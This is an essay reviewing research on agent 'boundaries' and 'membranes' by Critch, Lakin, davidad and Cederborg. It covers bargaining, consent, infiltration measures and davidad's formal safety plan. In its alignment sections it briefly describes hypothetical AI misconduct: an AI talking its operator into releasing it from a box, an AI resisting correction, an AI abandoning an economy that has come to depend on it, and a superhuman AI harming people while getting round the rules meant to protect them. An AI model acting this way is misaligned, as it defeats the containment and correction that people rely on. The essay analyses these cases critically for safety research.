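Critch points out that the theory treats the disagreement point as a constant, when what people do during a negotiation can change it. John Nash himself wrote about this limitation in 1953. The disagreement point stays constant only if something protects it, and for many people their home does this. If the café owner can't get through the bakery's steel door, or won't break the law, the first row of the table applies. A border can give the same protection to two countries that disagree about trade, since each can go back to running its own territory as long as neither invades.

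Another theory, the "coco" (cooperative/competitive) solution, needs no constant disagreement point but assumes that players can transfer utility to each other. Critch thought this ran into the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. John Wentworth replied that it requires only money, or something like it, and stakes small enough for each player's utility to be roughly linear in money. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the stakes in the games that matter most are too large for that. If he is right, the coco solution may fail in the negotiations where a protected fallback would matter most.

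To find out which fallbacks have protection, Critch asks three questions in order. Does each party have a strong physical membrane? If not, does a social convention protect the membrane? If there is no convention either, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's membranes from behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew which party they would be?

In the bakery example, suppose each person has an even chance of being the baker or the café owner, and that talks fail one time in ten. When talks succeed, the average share is £50 with or without threats. When they fail, the average payoff is £20 if the oven is safe and −£5 if it is smashed. Someone behind the veil can expect £47 a day with a rule against smashing ovens and £44.50 without one, so they would choose the rule.

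The bargaining argument needs a narrow causal condition: the café owner's actions must not change what the baker gets if she walks away. The boundary doesn't have to be one that the system makes itself, because a builder can fit the steel door. It doesn't have to be a Markov blanket either, since the café owner might hear every word through the bakery's thin walls and still be unable to lower the baker's fallback. But he could ruin that fallback by controlling a single bit, whether the oven works.

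Whether a boundary needs recognition depends on how far down Critch's list of questions we have to go. Under the first question, a strong enough door works even if nobody respects it. The second question relies on an existing convention, and the third relies on a convention that the parties never actually made. Critch could point out that a convention protecting a person's skin protects a membrane that already exists, but an unfenced field has no edge to protect until people agree on one.

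Vladimir Nesov commented that there may be bargaining inside the fallback too. If a bargain would violate someone's boundaries, the encounter escalates, and the parties can try again with tighter, less comfortable boundaries. The baker might lose her yard, then her shop, and have only her body left to protect. In that case, knowing where all her boundaries are doesn't give us a single disagreement point, because we also need to know which of them will hold.

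### The six examples

In Part 1, Critch gives six examples of layers that separate a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively. The examples fit the three concepts unevenly.

| Example | Does the system make it? | Does it screen off the inside? | Does it rest on convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell membrane | Yes | Roughly, with well-chosen variables | No |
| A person's skin | Yes | Roughly, if we include the senses and muscles | No, though the law protects it |
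| Fence around a family's yard | Not usually | Poorly | Partly |
| Firewall around a local network | No | Well, for network traffic | Yes |
| Lasting separation of social groups | Partly | Yes, while contact is rare | Sometimes |
| National border | No | Only for variables that officials define | Yes |

A fence lets through sound, smells and rain. It physically stops a dog, but a burglar can climb it, and his climb is a trespass because other people recognise the yard as the family's. A firewall screens off a network much better than a fence screens off a yard, but only for traffic that passes through it, so an employee with an infected memory stick can bypass it. Its rules are conventional because an administrator chose them and could change them.

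The social groups are the oddest case. For example, two branches of a family may not have spoken since a funeral. Their separation consists of a lack of contact, so there is no layer between them to divide into perceptions and actions. They maintain the separation themselves, but this isn't self-production in Maturana and Varela's sense. There may also be no rule against contact, since mutual dislike is enough to keep them apart.

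Self-production therefore clearly fits only the first two examples. A Markov blanket might fit all six, although for the national border it depends on categories that people have already agreed on. Critch also requires that a boundary not be "an entirely subjective judgement of the living system itself". A national border easily passes that test because neighbouring states recognise it too, but it could still be a convention, even if the agreement among those states is public and stable.

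### When a crossing is not a violation

Critch compares boundaries with social norms that keep living systems apart. In one example, Alex wants to hug his boss in a culture where people ask before touching. Her personal space is a kind of boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. In another, Betty is in a happy relationship and works where people don't discuss their love lives. Critch says she maintains an information boundary that protects the workplace from the details of her relationship.

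Either of them could break the norm without increasing what his formulas measure. The boss would perceive an unwanted hug, so the hug need not add to infiltration. Betty would tell her colleagues by speaking, which is an action, so nothing needs to leak out of her either. The problem in both cases is that somebody skipped a procedure.

Critch discusses permission in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, using the example of two paramecia (single-celled organisms) named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up and exchange DNA with Bailey. If this leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex forced the DNA in, the same molecules might end up in the same place, but Bailey's decision rule would not have led Bailey to open up.

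This account of consent is attractive because it doesn't require Bailey to understand anything, but it can count an infection as consensual. An influenza virus gets into a cell by attaching to molecules on the cell's surface, after which the cell's own machinery engulfs it. If a decision rule is anything that turns perceptions into actions, the cell has decided to let the virus in. Critch can reply that the infection soon stops the cell's rule from operating, whereas the DNA exchange does not. That reply works for a deadly virus but not for a swindler who takes a man's savings and leaves him able to make further decisions.

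We usually protect people from swindlers by adding conditions to consent. Critch admires the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a guide to how a powerful non-human institution (science) should treat people. Its conditions for consent are that subjects receive adequate information, understand it and agree voluntarily. These conditions go well beyond the paramecia example, and people have to settle among themselves what counts as adequate information.

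One reader of the essay objected to treating closed boundaries as the normal state and openness as the exception. A baby starts inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, a dying person may lose agency over years, and two people locked in a tiny closet have no personal space. The reader preferred to ask which boundaries would be effective in a given situation. Critch's test of consent is hard to apply to the baby, because a baby's own decisions can't authorise a vaccination. We let its parents decide, and law and custom determine who counts as a parent and what a parent may permit.

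### Boxes, corrections and broken predictions

*«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) applies the idea to a list of problems in AI alignment. One is containment, or keeping an AI system in a "box" that connects to the world only through restricted output channels. Critch advises defining the box by information flow, whereas some people have argued that an aligned AI wouldn't need a box because it would know to stay put if we preferred that. Containment clearly needs the informational concept, because a box that leaks has failed. Engineers build the box, and it should hold whether or not the AI system recognises it.

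Even here, an AI system's operator needs limits on what may pass through the permitted channel, as well as low leakage. If the system persuaded the operator to let it out using only the text screen he gave it, the text would count as an action and add nothing to exfiltration, however much information it carried.

Correction is a harder case. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Critch divides this into two requirements:

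1. The system must let people reach into its internal processes, for example to shut it down, stop an action before it happens or rewrite some of its code.
2. The system must not interfere too much with a person's thinking about whether to correct it. Critch credits Garrabrant with suggesting this part.

So the AI system opens its own boundary and leaves the human's closed. This helps show why corrigibility is difficult, because a system that is good at defending itself will tend to resist repairs. But a general rule of respect for boundaries can't produce this asymmetry. Critch's definition of a living system is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, so it could well include an AI system, and rewriting the system's code without its agreement would then be a violation. Something else has to determine whose boundary opens and to whom, and in practice that is ownership of the system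 or authority over it.

Critch's second requirement is that the AI system shouldn't tamper with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that reduce her autonomy. This also goes beyond his formulas, which don't distinguish an honest report about a fault from a misleading one, so the requirement needs a separate standard for acceptable influence.

Critch extends the idea further when he discusses mesa-optimisers, trained models that pursue goals of their own. People plan with simplified models of the world, which work if predicting from the simplified picture gives about the same result as simplifying what really happens:

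T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w)).

Here w is the full state of the world, Abstr removes detail, and T and T′ advance the full and simplified states, respectively, by one step. A driver might use a model in which pressing the brake slows the car. If an AI system changes the car so that the brake sometimes does nothing, details she used to ignore now affect the result, and she can no longer choose actions for their effects. Critch counts this as a kind of boundary violation.

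The condition is about information, and breaking it doesn't require a convention. But it is too broad, because a new motorway can ruin a shopkeeper's method of predicting his sales without violating any of his boundaries. To distinguish building the motorway from sabotaging someone's brakes, we would have to decide which predictions people are entitled to rely on.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the same agent each choose whether to cooperate, and they always choose alike. Critch says no Markov blanket makes one twin independent of an environment that contains the other, so a twin should treat the pair as one organism for this decision. The claim about independence is true of a blanket at a single moment, because each twin's interior contains information about the other's. But if the twins' reasoning is deterministic, the first twin's interior and perceptions are enough to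 predict her next action, and observing the second twin doesn't improve the prediction. Infiltration, as defined by the formula in Part 3a, is then zero even though the twins' choices are linked.

### The electrician, the bank account and the park

Critch's most practical proposal is scoped consequentialism. A consequentialist agent chooses actions for their results, which is dangerous if it will use any means to get them. A scoped consequentialist has both a goal and a scope, which is the set of features of the world it may consider and use in pursuing the goal. Many jobs already work this way. Critch thinks it would be a mistake to make the scope part of the goal, as one more thing to maximise, because the scope restricts how the agent works and what it thinks about, as well as the outcome.

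Critch's example is an electrician. You let her into your home to do repairs, and she may affect the rest of your life through those repairs. She may not sneak in and unplug the living-room heater, even if that would prevent electrical problems. She also may not rig your thermostat to send emails to your mother from your account, although the thermostat is electrical. Joking about *Game of Thrones* after overhearing you discuss it on the phone is also outside her job, but nobody minds.

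An AI assistant that behaved like this electrician would be very useful, but the boundary it respected would be conventional. The electrician might use the same screwdriver on the same thermostat for the repair and for the emails, and only your agreement with her puts one inside the job and the other outside. Critch mentions that your landlord may decide whether she can come in, depending on your agreement with the landlord. A change in the lease could therefore change who can open the boundary without changing any wall, wire or flow of information. Critch also limits his claim, saying that research on natural boundaries could help "to the extent that scopes are natural boundaries".

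Critch is less careful when he discusses AI systems that do too much. His examples include moving money from one company to another without permission and destroying a beautiful park to build a road. He says we can express the boundaries of the accounts and the park as approximate directed Markov blankets.

Suppose a company has £500 in its account and the bank receives a correct password with an order to pay out £200. The next balance will be £300 whether the treasurer or a thief typed the order. If the account's passive boundary consists of the orders that reach the bank, knowing who typed the order doesn't improve our prediction of the balance, so the theft produces no infiltration. We could instead define the passive boundary as the treasurer's own decisions. The theft would then bypass it, as we want, but only because we chose the variables using the company's rules about who controls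 the money.

The park has the opposite problem. It leaks constantly, because rain, birds and seeds come in from every side, but nobody is harming it. If the city council properly approves the road, the same bulldozers can destroy the same trees without breaking any rule. Someone might still think the road is a terrible idea, but they would be objecting because of the park's value, not because of who had the right to cross its edge.

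### Are boundaries more basic than preferences?

Throughout Part 3b, Critch avoids writing that people prefer others to respect their boundaries, because he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. He argues that different observers can often detect a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, whereas preferences are subjective and show up only indirectly, in behaviour.

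Critch's discussion of changing preferences suggests a further reason. An AI system that aims to satisfy people's preferences might do so by changing them, but changing them wouldn't make it easier to follow a rule about how the system may influence people. Critch points out that we have no rule for updating preferences comparable to Bayes' theorem for beliefs. He doesn't want to prevent all preference change, since people cooperate partly by coming to want what those around them want, and he hopes embryology might offer clues about when to be open to it.

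The claim holds up best for bodies. A doctor can find the edge of an unconscious stranger's body without knowing what the stranger wants. The claim is weaker for homes, jobs and bank accounts, where counting bits doesn't reveal the owner. Those boundaries are still easier to check than a person's private wishes, because people record their agreements in leases, contracts and account records. But objectivity based on recorded agreements is different from the kind Critch describes.

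Consent weakens the claim further. Even when everyone agrees where a boundary is, we can't tell whether a particular crossing violates it without knowing what the person inside has decided, and that decision usually depends on their preferences. So boundaries reduce how much an AI system needs to know about preferences, but don't let it ignore them altogether. To enter a house, an assistant has to get a yes or no from the right person, which is far easier than working out everything that person values.

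### Critch's later writing

Critch's later essays made consent central to the idea of boundaries. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) considered civilisations that can't communicate but might still arrive at the same norms by reasoning about one another. He thought norms of respect for boundaries were good candidates for these shared norms. He wrote that respecting a boundary means approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side.

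By this standard, "Get my consent before entering my home" is a deeper norm than "Copy this season's fashions". Critch's other examples include that one company shouldn't have unfettered access to another's bank accounts and that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He postpones the argument for why such norms are deeper. A reviewer found it plausible, but far from clear, that boundaries would play a key role, and wrote that Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics to support the idea. The reviewer added that distant civilisations might share norms we have never thought of, such as a hatred of logarithmic spirals.

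Critch (2026) partly supplied the argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two friends trying to meet in Paris without being able to contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Critch asks what beings from many successful civilisations would answer if they were all trying to give the same verdict on a moral question. He argues that they would call stealing bad, because any group with plans and resources needs some of those resources to stay where it expects them to be.

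In the comments, Critch says that his definition of stealing grew out of the boundaries series. He had looked for ordinary words for pushing or pulling things through boundaries, and "stealing" was the word for taking something out of someone else's boundary. By his definition, a thief violates the resource boundaries of an agent capable of coordination, does so without permission, and predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. This excludes stable predation and parasitism, because everyone involved can anticipate them. A wolf that kills and eats a deer breaks through a boundary the deer made itself, but it isn't stealing if it does what wolves always do. The definition therefore relies more on permission and shared expectations than on membranes or information flow.

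Wei Dai, a critic of the essay, replied that he "kills" his AI coding agents and "steals" from them all the time, by stopping those that go wrong and reclaiming their resources. A civilisation of agents that all shared the same aims might do the same and never regard stealing as a moral issue. Critch asked how often Dai steps in. If he takes over after more than half of the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), Critch thinks it makes more sense to draw the boundary around Dai and the program together. Another commenter answered more simply that coding agents don't currently have any resource boundaries or rights for Dai to violate. Critch bases the boundary on the pattern of control, while the commenter bases it on what people have granted the agents. If people start giving AI agents their own budgets and accounts, the commenter's answer will change, even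 if Dai steps in just as often.

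## Intact membranes as a definition of safety

Chris Lakin uses membranes for a more specific purpose than Critch does. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), he suggests that an agent's safety might largely consist in preserving its membrane. A bacterium survives only if its membrane stays intact, a nation keeps its sovereignty only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Lakin calls breaking through a membrane "piercing" and proposes to measure it with Critch's infiltration. Low infiltration across an agent's Markov blanket would indicate that nothing had pierced its membrane.

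Lakin means this definition as a bare minimum. A woman whose membrane is intact stays safe and controls everything inside it, but her business may still fail. Like Critch, he wants a rule an AI system could follow without knowing her preferences. He thinks piercing covers a good part of safety but not all of it, and he invites readers to name harms that don't involve piercing.

Lakin's examples support the claim that an agent is safe only if its membrane is intact. A definition of safety also needs the converse, that an agent with an intact membrane is safe. Lakin comes close to asserting this for the body when he writes that you don't die if your physical boundary isn't violated. But a commenter on another of his essays, *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), pointed out that you could starve someone by emptying the local supermarkets, or wipe out humanity by blocking out the sun, without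 violating anyone's boundary. The reply was that emptying the supermarkets probably violates the farmer's boundary, if not the customer's, and that blocking the sun could be a violation too.

### Why Lakin prefers "membrane"

One reason for using the word "membrane" is to avoid a misunderstanding about "boundaries". In everyday speech, a person who "sets boundaries" is announcing personal limits, such as no phone calls after ten. An essay in Lakin's series, *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone* (2023), calls it annoying to explain every time that this is not the intended meaning. The essay takes the term from Critch, who had written that a boundary in his sense could also be called a membrane.

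Lakin gives another reason in *Agent membranes and causal distance* (2024). He describes membranes as things that maintain themselves despite disturbances, and says they are best understood as living. A bacterium controls what comes in and goes out through channels in its membrane, which gives it what Lakin calls causal distance from threats. Physical distance can also provide causal distance, since it is hard for anyone to shoot you if you live a thousand miles from everyone else.

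The second reason adds a condition that Lakin's measure doesn't check. Infiltration has the same value whether a patient's body or a hospital maintains her skin. One of Lakin's examples in the same essay is a computer system in which only certain processes have the keys to a resource, and someone else usually maintains such a system. So although the word "membrane" suggests a boundary that the agent makes or maintains, the proposed test of safety depends only on the flow of information.

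Lakin does care about maintenance when he discusses protection. He says a sword can pierce a cat only if there is a sword, the two collide, and the cat fails to defend itself. We can therefore protect the cat by removing swords, keeping them away from cats, or toughening the cat. For people, the last option could include better vaccines, or an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages. A commenter worried that people would use such defences to strike inside one another's boundaries, as they have with almost all weapons. The person who replied shared the worry but gave encryption as an exception, because being good at keeping secrets doesn't make anyone better at stealing them.

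### What counts as piercing

When a commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asked what "piercing" meant and listed seven test cases, davidad replied with a definition and a verdict on each case. He began by saying that boundaries partition a causal model rather than physical space, and that this causal model is abstracted from a more detailed model of the physical world.

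Suppose the detailed model describes a room down to the molecules in the air. The abstract model might have variables only for the state of the room and for what a woman in it perceives, thinks and does. It has an arrow from the room to her perceptions and another from her perceptions to her thoughts, but no arrow from the room directly to her thoughts. Her boundary consists of missing arrows like this one. If somebody fills the room with an odourless anaesthetic, the detailed model predicts that she will pass out, but the abstract model predicts that she will keep thinking as usual.

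For davidad, an action pierces a boundary if it causes the abstract model's prediction error to rise. He measures this error relative to that of the best model that has the same variables but may include any arrows across the boundary. He needs this comparison because people are hard to predict even when nothing pierces their boundaries. If the woman flies to Lisbon on a whim, both models may predict it equally badly, and nothing has pierced her boundary.

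This definition is closely related to Critch's infiltration. To see how, we can score each model by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A model that gave the outcome a probability of ½ loses 1 bit, and a model that was certain and right loses nothing. We also assume that both models make the best predictions their arrows allow. In the notation used for Critch's formulas, the argument has three steps:

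1. The abstract model predicts the next viscera and actions from the present viscera, actions and perceptions. Its average loss is lowest when it uses the true conditional probabilities. That lowest loss is the remaining uncertainty, H(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).
2. The larger model can also use the present environment, so its lowest average loss is H(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).
3. The gap between them is I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ), the infiltration at that step.

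In the coin world, the two losses are the observer's uncertainty before and after she sees the coin.

Applying the same argument to the outside gives exfiltration. If the larger model is allowed to add arrows in both directions from one step to the next, the total gap is infiltration plus exfiltration. A device that read people's minds without affecting them would therefore pierce their boundaries by davidad's definition. Lakin mentions exfiltration only as something that may also be useful to track.

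Davidad's definition has two features that Critch's formula lacks. The first is a counterfactual comparison. An AI system is responsible only for the error it causes, which we find by running the detailed model with and without its action. If the coin world would have a 10% leak without the system's action and a 50% leak with it, infiltration rises from 0.052 to 0.311 bits, so the system has caused 0.259 bits. If the leak would have been 50% either way, the system has caused none.

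The other feature is a standard of normal operation. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, davidad says, but a sound does if it causes damage or exceeds the boundary's "operating conditions". A bang that bursts an eardrum comes in through the ear, as speech does, so it need not add to infiltration. To count it as piercing, we have to fit the abstract model to normal hearing and then leave it alone. With such a fixed model, the gap on the inside becomes

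infiltration + average D(p ‖ m),

where p stands for the true probabilities given the present viscera, actions and perceptions, m for the probabilities the fixed model assigns, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The extra term measures mismatch. It is zero as long as the model's assumptions about ordinary life hold, and it can grow when something strange happens to a person even if no information bypasses her senses. It also helps with the bullet that Critch's formula treated as a perception when the time steps were very short, because a model of ordinary perception predicts a bullet's effects badly.

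### The seven cases

| What somebody does to you | Piercing? | davidad's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks and distracts you | Probably not | Speech uses the usual flow through the senses |
| Destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals must secure food, water and air |
| Withholds a cure while you are dying | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual impact |
| Seals your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | People can typically walk to nearby streets |
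| Gives you food you would have bought | Probably not | You have the typical control over accepting it |
| Offers a bad trade, knowing an ad has primed you to accept | Definitely not | The trader didn't corrupt your tendencies |
| Shows you the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad works like typical human influence |

The sealed house shows how much depends on what counts as typical. Suppose that when a woman sets out for the street, a model of ordinary life gives her a 99% chance of getting there. Once the concrete has set, she never gets there. The model assigned that outcome a probability of 1%, so its loss is 6.6 bits each time she tries, up from an average of 0.08 bits. A model refitted to her new situation would predict that she stays indoors, and its loss would be zero.

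The concrete doesn't bypass her senses or muscles. She can see it, and it physically blocks her, so it need not add to infiltration or exfiltration. It counts as piercing because the definition compares her life with a typical one. davidad says that adding concrete around someone who is already effectively imprisoned would not pierce anything, because the definition counts only additional error. A rule against piercing therefore gives a prisoner little protection from a second jailer as long as the first one stays.

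Davidad's reasoning about the house seems to apply to food as well. A woman with nothing to eat also leaves ordinary life behind, and after a few weeks a model fitted to well-fed people will predict her movements badly too. He could answer that hunger has been common enough in history for a good model of people to include it, but then whether starving someone counts as piercing would depend on how much famine there was in the modeller's data. In practice, davidad doesn't rely on the boundary to prevent starvation. He says an AI safety agenda will also need a handful of constructive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable.

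Under davidad's definition, whether withholding a cure violates a patient's boundary depends on a counterfactual. A commenter asked whether he was sure that withholding it was no violation, even if the disease was about to violate the patient's boundary and the cure would have prevented it. By his definition, the disease pierces the boundary, and a bystander who keeps the cure in her bag causes no extra error.

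But it isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A comment on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves and then stops maintaining it. Stopping causes no harm compared with a world in which the system does nothing from that day on, but it causes a catastrophe compared with one in which nobody built the system. A rule based on piercing has to specify which world to use for the comparison. The reply to the comment said instead that if the system had promised to support people, breaking the agreement would be theft. That may well be right, but it makes the violation depend on an agreement rather than a causal model.

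Speech is the mildest case, but it led one participant in the thread to doubt that piercing is objective. This participant wrote that in most everyday cases, people who feel distracted should become less distractible, because anyone who can simply declare where their boundaries are can exploit others. On this view, blowing an airhorn in someone's ear is different because society agrees to blame the person who did it. davidad would explain the airhorn by the damage it does or by the limits of normal hearing. Social agreement and davidad's explanation lead to the same judgment about airhorns, but they could lead to different judgments about a neighbour whose music is within the normal range of hearing but against the building's rules.

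Another test of these limits is a customer who sees an ad and then accepts a bad deal. A trader who happens to turn up at the right moment does not pierce the customer's membrane, since the customer's tendencies would have been the same without him. Whoever showed the ad did change those tendencies, and whether that pierced the membrane depends on whether the change was within the range of typical human influence. davidad calls this a weak point of the concept, because existing advertising patterns are "already pretty bad" and yet the model predicts them well.

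Davidad suggests two remedies. The stricter one is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Human-level AI supervisors, kept in isolation, would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The other is to apply a criterion for deception, but this requires describing people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says isn't entirely accurate. A commenter thought the ban probably wasn't an option, because companies and countries were already using such systems against one another and advertisers had a direct incentive to violate boundaries.

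What is typical also changes. If AI-written persuasion becomes as common as television advertising, a model fitted to recent data will predict its effects well, and the persuasion will stop counting as piercing. Keeping an old model could avoid this, but harmless novelties would then count as piercing too. Even welcome changes can cause a large mismatch. A deaf man who hears for the first time through an implant is far outside his ordinary operating conditions.

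Consent can account for welcome changes. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad gives consent to surgery as his example of what he calls a boundary protocol. The surgeon's cut still causes an error in a model that assumes an intact body, so we need a separate record of what the patient agreed to.

### Drawing the membrane narrowly or widely

Another commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suspected that the difficulties would arise for any definition of a membrane. The commenter argued that, given a definition, it should be fairly easy to list ways of torturing or destroying an agent without piercing its membrane, or to show that the definition can't work when other agents have similar membranes.

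A membrane drawn at the skin can stay intact while someone ruins you by destroying your food, isolating you or killing your family. One participant suggested handling the food case by widening the membrane to include your property, but the person who had posed the test cases replied that the food sources belong to a farmer. The membrane would then have to include things you depend on but don't own.

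Widening the membrane creates the second problem. The commenter's deliberately absurd example was someone who claims an entire US state as a membrane and will be safe if nobody pierces it. Other people would have to pierce that membrane constantly, and many of their membranes would overlap with it. To decide which crossings are acceptable, we would have to ask what everyone had implicitly consented to. The commenter said the decision would then depend entirely on implied consent, so the membrane would add nothing. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety.

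One reply objected that this claim covered every possible definition but had no step-by-step argument to support it. The replier thought overlapping membranes were the interesting case. In this view, friends who work well together form a larger being with its own membrane, and so do a family, a company and a city. A full theory might combine all the possible membranes, giving most of the weight to those of individual people. Killing someone's family would then pierce the family's membrane even if it left the survivor's own intact.

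This would deal with many of the examples, but somebody has to set the weights. The person who replied hoped the weights would follow from a general way of identifying agents, so that nobody would have to write "protect humans" into the theory. But identifying agents is different from deciding how much they matter. Few people would want an AI system to protect a criminal gang's membrane, even though a gang works together at least as well as most families do.

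Another reply accepted that killing a person's family would emotionally harm most people, but said the harm depended on their interpretations and emotional beliefs, which are flexible in principle. This keeps the membrane narrow, but the argument is unreasonable because it would also excuse almost any cruelty whose victim is hurt by learning of it.

Another participant conjectured that the dilemma could be proved, at least in a probabilistic form. Most membrane properties chosen without reference to what is inside would be either too weak to stop an adversary from damaging the inside or so strict that they damage the interests of the being they protect. Damage here means moving the world towards states that go against the preferences of the being inside. If the conjecture is right, the theory has to take preferences into account, although Lakin likes it partly because it does without them.

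The dilemma is a serious objection to defining safety as an intact membrane. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim, which Lakin and davidad both accept, that protecting membranes is part of safety. They can draw the membrane narrowly and add goals for food, water and air. But those goals then have to cover everything else outside the membrane that a person can lose, including her family and friends, and a handful of goals may not be enough.

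### Hurting Steve without touching him

In the hardest case in the thread, an AI system enforces membranes, and a man named Steve has an enemy, Bob, who knew him before the system was built. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them, but makes sure that Steve never finds out. Infiltration is zero because nothing inside Steve's membrane changes, and mismatch is zero because no model of him becomes less accurate as a result. Exfiltration is also zero, because Bob can work from his own memories and doesn't need to extract any information from Steve.

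Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for a person will say that Bob hasn't hurt Steve. On that view, the victims are the new minds, and a rule that protected everyone's membrane might protect theirs. But Bob could mistreat them without piercing any membrane, for instance by creating them in miserable conditions. Many people also believe that secretly torturing a man's children wrongs him as well as them.

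The researcher Thomas Cederborg set out this argument at greater length in 2024, in work that Lakin helped to fund. He accepts that designers could close this particular loophole. His main concern is an AI system that is cleverer than the designers and wants to hurt Steve. Making the system care about membranes doesn't help, because it can hurt him while leaving his membrane intact. The designers would have to block attacks that no human can think of. They would face the same problem if they tried to confine such a system by closing every escape route they could find.

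Cederborg concludes that a membrane can reliably protect Steve only if it prevents a powerful AI system from wanting to hurt him. It must therefore extend to the choice of which preferences about Steve the system adopts. He calls this the Extended Membrane feature. His argument is about an autonomous system that takes its goals from billions of people, applies the same rules to all of them and gives them the same type of membrane. The comment about Steve is similarly restricted, and says that membranes might still be useful against other dangers, such as less powerful systems or ones whose designers missed their target.

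One such system would implement coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. According to the comment, a small group of fanatics could dominate the result. If they believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and Steve is a heretic, a system that successfully follows humanity's extrapolated wishes may aim to torture him.

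The extension gives Steve a say only over his preferences that refer to himself, not over everything he cares about. He and a stranger can each have that say without contradiction. But if they both care deeply about how an AI system treats a historical monument and want opposite things, no system can satisfy both of them, so Steve may still be very unhappy about what happens to the monument.

Cederborg claims only that the feature is necessary, so it is useful for ruling out proposals that clearly lack it. He illustrates this with Gregg, who sincerely believes that any AI system must hurt heretics as much as possible and regards most people as heretics. Any acceptable proposal will appal Gregg, so his approval of a proposal is enough reason to reject it. His disapproval is very little evidence that a proposal is acceptable, since he would also reject a system that tortured everyone, including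 the faithful.

Gregg is also a problem for Critch's idea that people might have agreed on protected fallbacks from behind a veil of ignorance. Cederborg argues that if two people like Gregg regard each other as heretics, no fallback is acceptable to both. A veil could make them agree only by changing their moral views.

Cederborg's argument is strongest against incomplete definitions of harm. Even a correct proof that Bob's system will never pierce Steve's membrane would not help Steve, because the attack he faces doesn't involve piercing. The proof would only spare a designer from listing the ways the system might pierce the membrane. The argument is less conclusive about the remedy, because a system that doesn't want to hurt Steve can still ruin him as a side effect of something else. He would need the ordinary protections as well.

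The remedy also changes what a membrane is. No part of Steve's body marks the point at which an AI system acquires its goals, and that point may be in an office he has never visited. Giving him a say there is like giving him a vote or a veto, which he would have only if the system's builders agreed or somebody could force them to give it to him.

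## Boundary rules in davidad's safety plan

Davidad needs boundaries that a computer can reason about, because he wants proof that an AI system will respect them before anyone switches it on. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad sketched a plan for an AI system that would end the "acute risk period", the years in which a badly designed AI system might cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. The plan has four main steps:

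1. AI assistants ("modellers") help people write a mathematical model of the world, at levels from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects. Human experts review the changes, much as programmers review one another's code.
2. Other assistants ("elicitors") help people write a specification in the model's language, which separates acceptable futures from unacceptable ones. Some elicitors look for futures that satisfy everything written so far but that people would hate.
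3. Training inside the model produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A checking program then tries to prove a limit on how likely the policy is to break the specification.
4. Representatives of the people affected use a formal bargaining procedure to choose a policy, and decide whether to deploy it for a limited time.

Nobody knows exactly how the world works, so the model is a set of models, and the proof has to hold for all of them. If three models give chances of 1 in a million, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 30 that a plan kills somebody, the checker has to use 1 in 30.

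People approve the variables before training starts, which addresses one worry about Markov blankets, that a machine might choose a blanket that its plans happen not to disturb. But the proof is only as reliable as the model. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, reports that he expects the model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer found that very implausible and doubted that the method could prove even one robot factory safe.

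### What the rules would forbid

Davidad's plan uses boundaries in its second step. Kolly and Segerie explain that he proposes to write most of the specification as a list of Markov blanket violations to avoid. Most items are prohibitions because the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, and listing what to avoid is easier than describing everything people value. A few items instead describe the job the system is there to do.

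In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says he ultimately wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He takes this three-way division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. A system could disrespect autonomy without doing harm, for example by locking a healthy man in a comfortable clinic, where he might never be injured but would lose control over his life.

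Lakin didn't see how boundaries could help with cooperation. Davidad answered that an AI system could use them to find the humans in its model of the world, and then define a cooperative game with those humans as players. Otherwise, a system that could predict people very well might treat them like computer-controlled characters in a video game.

Suppose a farmer and an AI system can earn £100 a day together, while alone the farmer would earn £20 and the system £40. If the system treats the farmer as a predictable part of its environment, it will offer her the least she will accept, just over £20. If it treats her as a player and uses the Nash bargaining solution, she gets £40.

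Lakin had been thinking along similar lines, and said that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their insides. If you could scan and simulate someone's brain, the boundary would stop working as an abstraction. Davidad's suggestion is meant for that situation, since the farmer would remain a player however well the system could predict her. A Markov blanket might help the system locate her, but her right to bargain comes from the designers' decision about who counts as a player. Davidad said he hadn't thought much about this use of boundaries.

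### Are a few prohibitions enough?

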